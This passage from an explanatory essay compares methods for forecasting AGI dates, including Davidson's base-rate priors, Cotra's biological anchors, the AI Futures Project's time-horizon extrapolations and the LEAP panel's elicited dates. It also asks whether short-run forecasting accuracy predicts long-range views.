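| 2 | 0.9% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| 3 | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.8% |
| 4 | 7.0% | 6.9% | 2.8% |
| 5 | 18.1% | 15.8% | 2.6% |

For the first two years, a forecast that AI revenue will triple and a forecast that the economy will grow at nearly its usual rate would both be right. After that, the forecast of ordinary growth could either fail badly or hold up well. Its early success doesn't show which will happen, so today's normal-looking output figures are weak evidence that AI's economic effects will stay small.

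The table is only a rough guide to AI's contribution to output because it measures revenue. Revenue can overstate that contribution if a company pays for an AI system instead of a contractor, since some of the new revenue then replaces old revenue. It can also understate it, because customers usually buy AI when it is worth more to them than it costs, and because falling prices can make revenue grow more slowly than use. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's third-quarter revenue by about $600 million.

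The two cases differ in AI revenue much earlier than in total output. In the third year, AI revenue grows by 200% in one case and 100% in the other, while economic growth differs by less than one percentage point. How much customers spend on AI, and how much of their work they use it for, are therefore better early evidence of AI's economic effects than national output.

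## From short-run accuracy to dates for AGI

Status-quo forecasting and trend extrapolation can both produce a date for AGI. Forecasters can estimate it from how long people usually take to achieve something that difficult, or from how fast AI is improving and how far it still has to go. Each calculation needs at least one number that nobody can measure, and short-run results provide little evidence about whether a forecaster's estimate of that number is right.

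### Counting failed years

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) treats each year since 1956, when AI research is usually said to have begun, as a failed attempt to build AGI. Davidson defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money.

Laplace's rule of succession, which Grilo compared with Metaculus's forecasts, would have given AGI a 50% chance of success in the first year of research and 91% within ten years, which nobody should believe of an ambitious project. Davidson therefore lets the forecaster choose the first-year chance, p. In the version he mostly uses, the chance of success next year after n failed years is

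1/(n + 1/p)

If p is 1 in 100, the chance of AGI in the next year after 70 failed years is 1 in 170, or about 0.6%. The chance of ten more failed years is 169/170 × 170/171 × … × 178/179, which simplifies to 169/179. The chance of AGI within ten years is therefore 10/179, or about 5.6%. A forecaster who ignored the failures and stayed at 1% a year would put the chance at 9.6%.

The same rule gives a median date, the year by which the chance of AGI reaches 50%.

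| First-year chance | Chance next year | Chance within ten years | Median date, from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace's rule) | 1.4% | 12.3% | 2097 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.6% | 5.6% | 2195 |
| 1 in 300 | 0.3% | 2.6% | 2395 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.9% | 3095 |

Each further year without AGI moves the median date two years later, because the forecast starts a year later and counting that year as another failure adds a year to the median wait.

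The choice of p matters far more than the failures. Seventy failures reduce a p of 1 in 100 by about 40% but a p of 1 in 1,000 by only 7%, because someone who expected AGI to take a thousand years learns little from the first seventy. AI's long record of missed dates is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. Davidson concludes that anyone who gave AGI less than about a 5% chance by 2036 must have believed, before the research started, that it would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

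He chooses p from reference classes such as technologies that a serious scientific field set out to build, inventions that transformed work, and famous mathematical conjectures. For example, if researchers solve a quarter of hard computer science problems within 20 years, his rule gives a first-year chance of 1 in 61. His preferred range for AGI is 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, with a central value of 1 in 300. He calls all the arguments for these numbers fairly weak and thinks a reasonable person could differ by a factor of three or more.

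A reader of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, Epoch AI's explanation of Davidson's model, objected that AGI had no clear "first trial" to which anyone could assign a sensible probability. Davidson accepts that a constant yearly chance of AGI is unrealistic. However, he also tried models in which AGI requires several steps in sequence. The yearly chance in these models starts much lower, but after a few decades it is within a factor of two of the simple model's, because a forecaster who doesn't know how many steps remain has to allow for there being only one.

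A more serious weakness is that the model leaves out what AI systems can do. In 2021 Davidson thought this made its near-term forecasts too high, since the best systems were nowhere near AGI. Now it looks more likely to make them too low. The model gives a lower chance of AGI in 2026 than in 2021, however much AI systems have improved in between.

### Counting research and computing power

Davidson also measures attempts by research effort instead of calendar years, counting every 1% increase in the total amount of AI research ever done. Research effort in the United States has typically grown by 4.3% a year and AI research by about 11%, so a year of AI research contains about two and a half times as many of these increases as a typical year of US research. The 64 years to 2020 then count as about 159 failures, and the 16 years to 2036 as about 40 further attempts. With a first-year chance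 of 1 in 300, the chance of AGI by 2036 is roughly 40/(300 + 159 + 40), or 8%, compared with 4% when attempts are counted in calendar years.

In a third version, an attempt is a 1% increase in the most computing power anyone has used to develop an AI system. To compare computing power with research, Davidson uses the 44-fold fall in the computing power needed to match AlexNet. That fall equals about five and a half doublings of computing power, and it happened while total AI research roughly doubled. In his main case, he therefore counts five doublings of computing power as equal to one doubling of research, which takes about 16 years at the ordinary pace.

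By this measure, the growth in computing power from 1956 to 2020 counts as about 190 ordinary years of failure. To estimate how many attempts are still to come, the forecaster has to extrapolate prices and budgets. Davidson assumes that computing power will become 100 times cheaper by 2036. If the cost of the largest training run also rises from $4.6 million to $100 million, the two changes together add about 36 ordinary years, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is 7%. If the cost rises to $100 billion, they add nearly 70 years, and the chance is 13%.

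So this version of the base-rate model contains a trend, and its result depends on how long the forecaster expects the trend to continue. Davidson called $100 million a conservative assumption for 2036. Epoch AI estimated $60 million for 2023, and even at the slowest growth rate in its range, that figure would have passed $100 million in 2025.

| What counts as an attempt | Low first-year chance | Central | High |
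|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| 1% more research | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| 1% more computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% |

(The table gives Davidson's chances of AGI by 2036. The central figure for computing power is above both 7% and 13% because he gives half the weight to versions that start counting only once developers could afford about as much computation as a human brain performs in two weeks. That removes most of the failures.)

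Adding a trend raises the estimate less than one might expect, because fast growth in the past also means more past failures. If growth is steady from 1956 onward, the 16 years from 2020 to 2036 contain a fifth of all attempts from 1956 to 2036, however fast the growth is. The chance of AGI by 2036 therefore can't exceed 20%. To get a higher figure, a forecaster must either expect growth to speed up or ignore the early failures.

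Davidson's overall estimate of the probability of AGI, which gives some weight to AGI being impossible, was 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. He found anything from 1% to 18% plausible for 2036.

### Cotra's biological anchors

Cotra's model of 2020 turns growth into a date by dividing a distance by a speed. The distance is the gap between the computing power developers use now and the amount they would need. The speed is the yearly growth in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for improvements in training methods. If effective compute has to grow R-fold and grows g-fold every year, the wait in years is

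log R / log g

Past data give an estimate of g, but no trend shows how much computing power is enough for AGI. Cotra averaged several guesses from biology, and Davidson used two such quantities in one version of his model. A human brain performs about 10²⁴ calculations by the age of 30, and the nervous systems of all animals performed about 10⁴¹ over evolution. If a developer's computing power grew tenfold a year, going from the lower number to the higher one would take 17 years.

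Earlier forecasters also got very different dates by comparing computers with brains. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, Moravec predicted in 1988 that AGI would arrive in 2010, then in 1999 changed the date to 2040. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg each predicted the late 2020s.

Cotra's median forecast was around 2050, and in 2022 she moved her own median to 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* argues that 2050 now looks about twenty years too late, and that the main error was in the growth rate. It draws on John Crox's review, which compared the model's assumptions with Epoch AI's data and projections. Cotra was close on spending and the price of computing power, but she assumed that training methods would become about 30% more efficient each year, and the real figure was closer to 200%.

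The table shows how long effective compute would take to grow a trillion-fold, roughly the distance in the model.

| Yearly growth in effective compute | Years needed |
|---|---|
| 3.6-fold, as assumed | 22 |
| 8.3-fold, with only the efficiency figure corrected | 13 |
| 10.7-fold, from Epoch AI's data | 12 |

(The real model averages over several thresholds, so its dates differ from these.)

Correcting the efficiency figure alone removes nearly all the error. Cotra based her estimate mainly on the same 44-fold AlexNet improvement that Davidson used, and adjusted it towards slower progress. She wrote that she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other. Later research found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and recognising images as well as AlexNet had become an easy task.

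The guesses about the threshold caused less error. Astral Codex Ten reports that the highest and lowest guesses roughly cancelled out, and that keeping only the most plausible one would barely have changed the result. It is unclear to the blog's author whether this was due to sound method or luck. AGI doesn't exist yet, so even the most plausible guess could be wrong by several factors of ten.

One Astral Codex Ten reader, commenting on the post, suspected that Cotra had started with a date and fitted her assumptions to it. The reader argued that if she had used a higher efficiency figure, she might have adjusted something else to keep the result respectable. Someone replied that she had little freedom over that figure because only one suitable study existed. The reader pointed out that Cotra later listed about five other changes that each made her forecast date earlier, so the model did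 have room for adjustment. This shows that a careful forecaster could have reached an earlier date from the same evidence, though it doesn't show that Cotra was biased.

### From time horizons to an automated coder

The AI Futures models rely on METR's time horizons instead of comparisons with the human brain. Their first milestone on the way to AGI is an "Automated Coder", an AI so good at coding that a leading developer would rather lose all its human software engineers than lose the AI.

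The forecaster has to guess how long a time horizon an Automated Coder needs. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the model's authors, has asked whether a horizon of one month at an 80% success rate would be enough or whether it would have to be 100 years. To see how much this guess matters, we can start from Claude Mythos Preview's horizon of 3.1 hours in April 2026 and assume steady growth, with 2,000 hours in a working year.

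| Time horizon needed | Date if it doubles every 4 months | Date if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 working month | Early 2028 | Mid-2029 |
| 1 working year | Mid-2029 | Late 2031 |
| 3 working years | Late 2029 | Mid-2032 |
| 100 working years | Mid-2031 | Mid-2035 |

The highest threshold is 1,200 times the lowest, but at the faster rate the dates are less than three and a half years apart. As long as growth stays that fast, even a large error in the threshold moves the date by only a few years. The table's dates don't apply if no time horizon is long enough, though, and the AI Futures Project says it is unclear whether any finite time horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder.

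Kokotajlo's and Lifland's dates became later with the December 2025 model, but in April 2026 the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. New results from METR had persuaded both of them that time horizons were doubling about every four months instead of every five and a half.

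Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the time horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If time horizons double every four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. The change may be sensible, but he based it on his judgment of one AI system, not on the trend.

By August the project had added two other ways to set the threshold, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on coding uplift, or how much faster AI makes software engineers. Kokotajlo estimates that engineers now work twice as fast with AI, that the gain above normal speed doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. The gain would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, putting the date in mid-2028. If AI makes engineers only 4% faster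 today, which he considers roughly the lowest plausible figure, the same calculation gives 2030.

All three methods produced similar dates, but this agreement is only modest support for those dates because the same people chose the inputs for each method. They say they tried not to look at the results before choosing the inputs but may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. Their forecasts also assume that progress goes as fast as is technically feasible, so a deliberate slowdown would make the real dates later without showing the model was wrong.

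### The LEAP panel's dates

In spring 2026, LEAP asked its panelists for a date directly. The Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI as a commercially available AI system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job. Running it must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. (A footnote to the results words the definition differently, as outperforming the best humans on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.)

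Panelists gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists. The median was 80% among both experts and superforecasters. Assuming this would happen, experts gave a median date of 2050 and superforecasters gave 2047.

This order is the opposite of what the stereotype of cautious generalists and trend-following specialists would suggest. But a three-year difference is small compared with the experts' uncertainty. Their median forecasts gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The order also doesn't always hold. In the XPT, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, while domain experts gave 9%.

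People who quote 2050 without the condition make the panel sound more confident than it is. Someone who gives AGI an 80% chance before 2100, and a median of 2050 if it happens, gives it only a 40% chance by 2050. Their unconditional median is probably in the late 2050s. (This is a rough guide to the panel, because the median of one answer and the median of another may come from different people.)

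The panel's dates are far earlier than Davidson's base-rate model implies, but much later than extending the time-horizon trend would give. The median expert expected an 80% time horizon of eight hours by 2030. If that horizon then doubled every seven months, it would reach a working year around 2035. An expert could still reasonably choose 2050 if they expect growth to slow, or doubt that completing year-long software tasks is enough to meet the panel's definition of AGI. That definition covers every non-physical occupation, including ones in which AI systems may improve much more slowly than they do at coding.

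### Does short-run accuracy carry over?

The XPT results don't support choosing between these dates by trusting the people with the best recent record. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compared participants' accuracy on short-run questions with their views on risks to humanity by 2100. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

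This result is about risk, not dates for AGI, and nobody yet knows whose long-range views are right. Skill at short-range forecasting might still carry over to forecasts about 2100, but the most accurate participants didn't favour any particular view of the risks, so we can't use their accuracy to choose one. The test could also have missed a weak relationship between accuracy and views of the risks, because 38 questions give only a rough measure of each person's skill and few of them concerned AI.

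Extrapolations also become less reliable as they reach further ahead. Under Farmer and Lafond's formula, a 20-year forecast from a seven-year record has a typical error about eight times as large as a one-year forecast from the same record. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* is cautious about its own trend, which it "wouldn't dream of confidently extrapolating" for thirty years. Lifland's forecast in December 2025 was similarly uncertain, with a median of mid-2032 for an Automated Coder but a 10% chance that it would arrive after 2085.

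Extrapolators can reply that the known direction of an error is evidence even when its size is uncertain. Suppose a forecaster in 2026 expects AGI in 2050 because they assume that effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, and then learns that it has been growing 10.7-fold. If the faster growth continues, compute reaches the same threshold in about 2039. If growth stays that fast for only five more years and then falls to the assumed rate, the date is about 2046. The forecaster should move the date earlier in either case, but how far depends on how long the faster growth lasts.

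The argument is weaker for forecasters who have already corrected for past errors. In 2025 the AI Futures team moved its dates later, and in 2026 it moved them earlier, so the direction of its next error isn't obvious.

Astral Codex Ten's readers debated a stronger version of this reply. One argued that predictions that a trend will stop have a worse record than predictions that it will continue. In another comment, a reader suggested treating slower-than-trend, on-trend and faster-than-trend progress as equally likely, which would make AGI about 66% likely within five to ten years. A critic answered that the whole approach might fail, which could add decades or centuries. The case for equal chances also assumes that the trend leads to AGI within ten years, which the trend itself can't show.

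Short-run results test only part of a forecast for AGI. A forecaster who correctly predicted this year's time horizons has evidence about the growth rate, but none about whether a one-year time horizon is enough for AGI. The test is even weaker for a base-rate forecaster. If they started with a first-year chance of 1 in 100 and now put next year's chance at 1 in 170, another year without AGI lowers it only to 1 in 171, so almost nothing short of AGI could show that the starting number was badly wrong.

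People may underestimate both how fast AI will improve at measured tasks and how much it must improve to replace human workers. This would explain why most forecasts of language-model scores in 2021 and 2022 were too low, while Simon's date for machines that could do any human work and Moravec's first date for AGI were too early. At the rate of growth in computing power that Epoch AI later measured, the largest training run would have passed the total computation of a human brain's first 30 years in about 2021, without producing AGI.

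People may also raise the threshold for AGI as AI systems approach it. One Astral Codex Ten reader argued that ten or twenty years ago, anyone would have called a program AGI if it could write poetry, describe images and write code. Another agreed, but said people had expected something more exciting and so changed the meaning to AI that at least matches humans. Fixed definitions such as LEAP's prevent some of this, but the panelists will still have to decide whether a system meets them.
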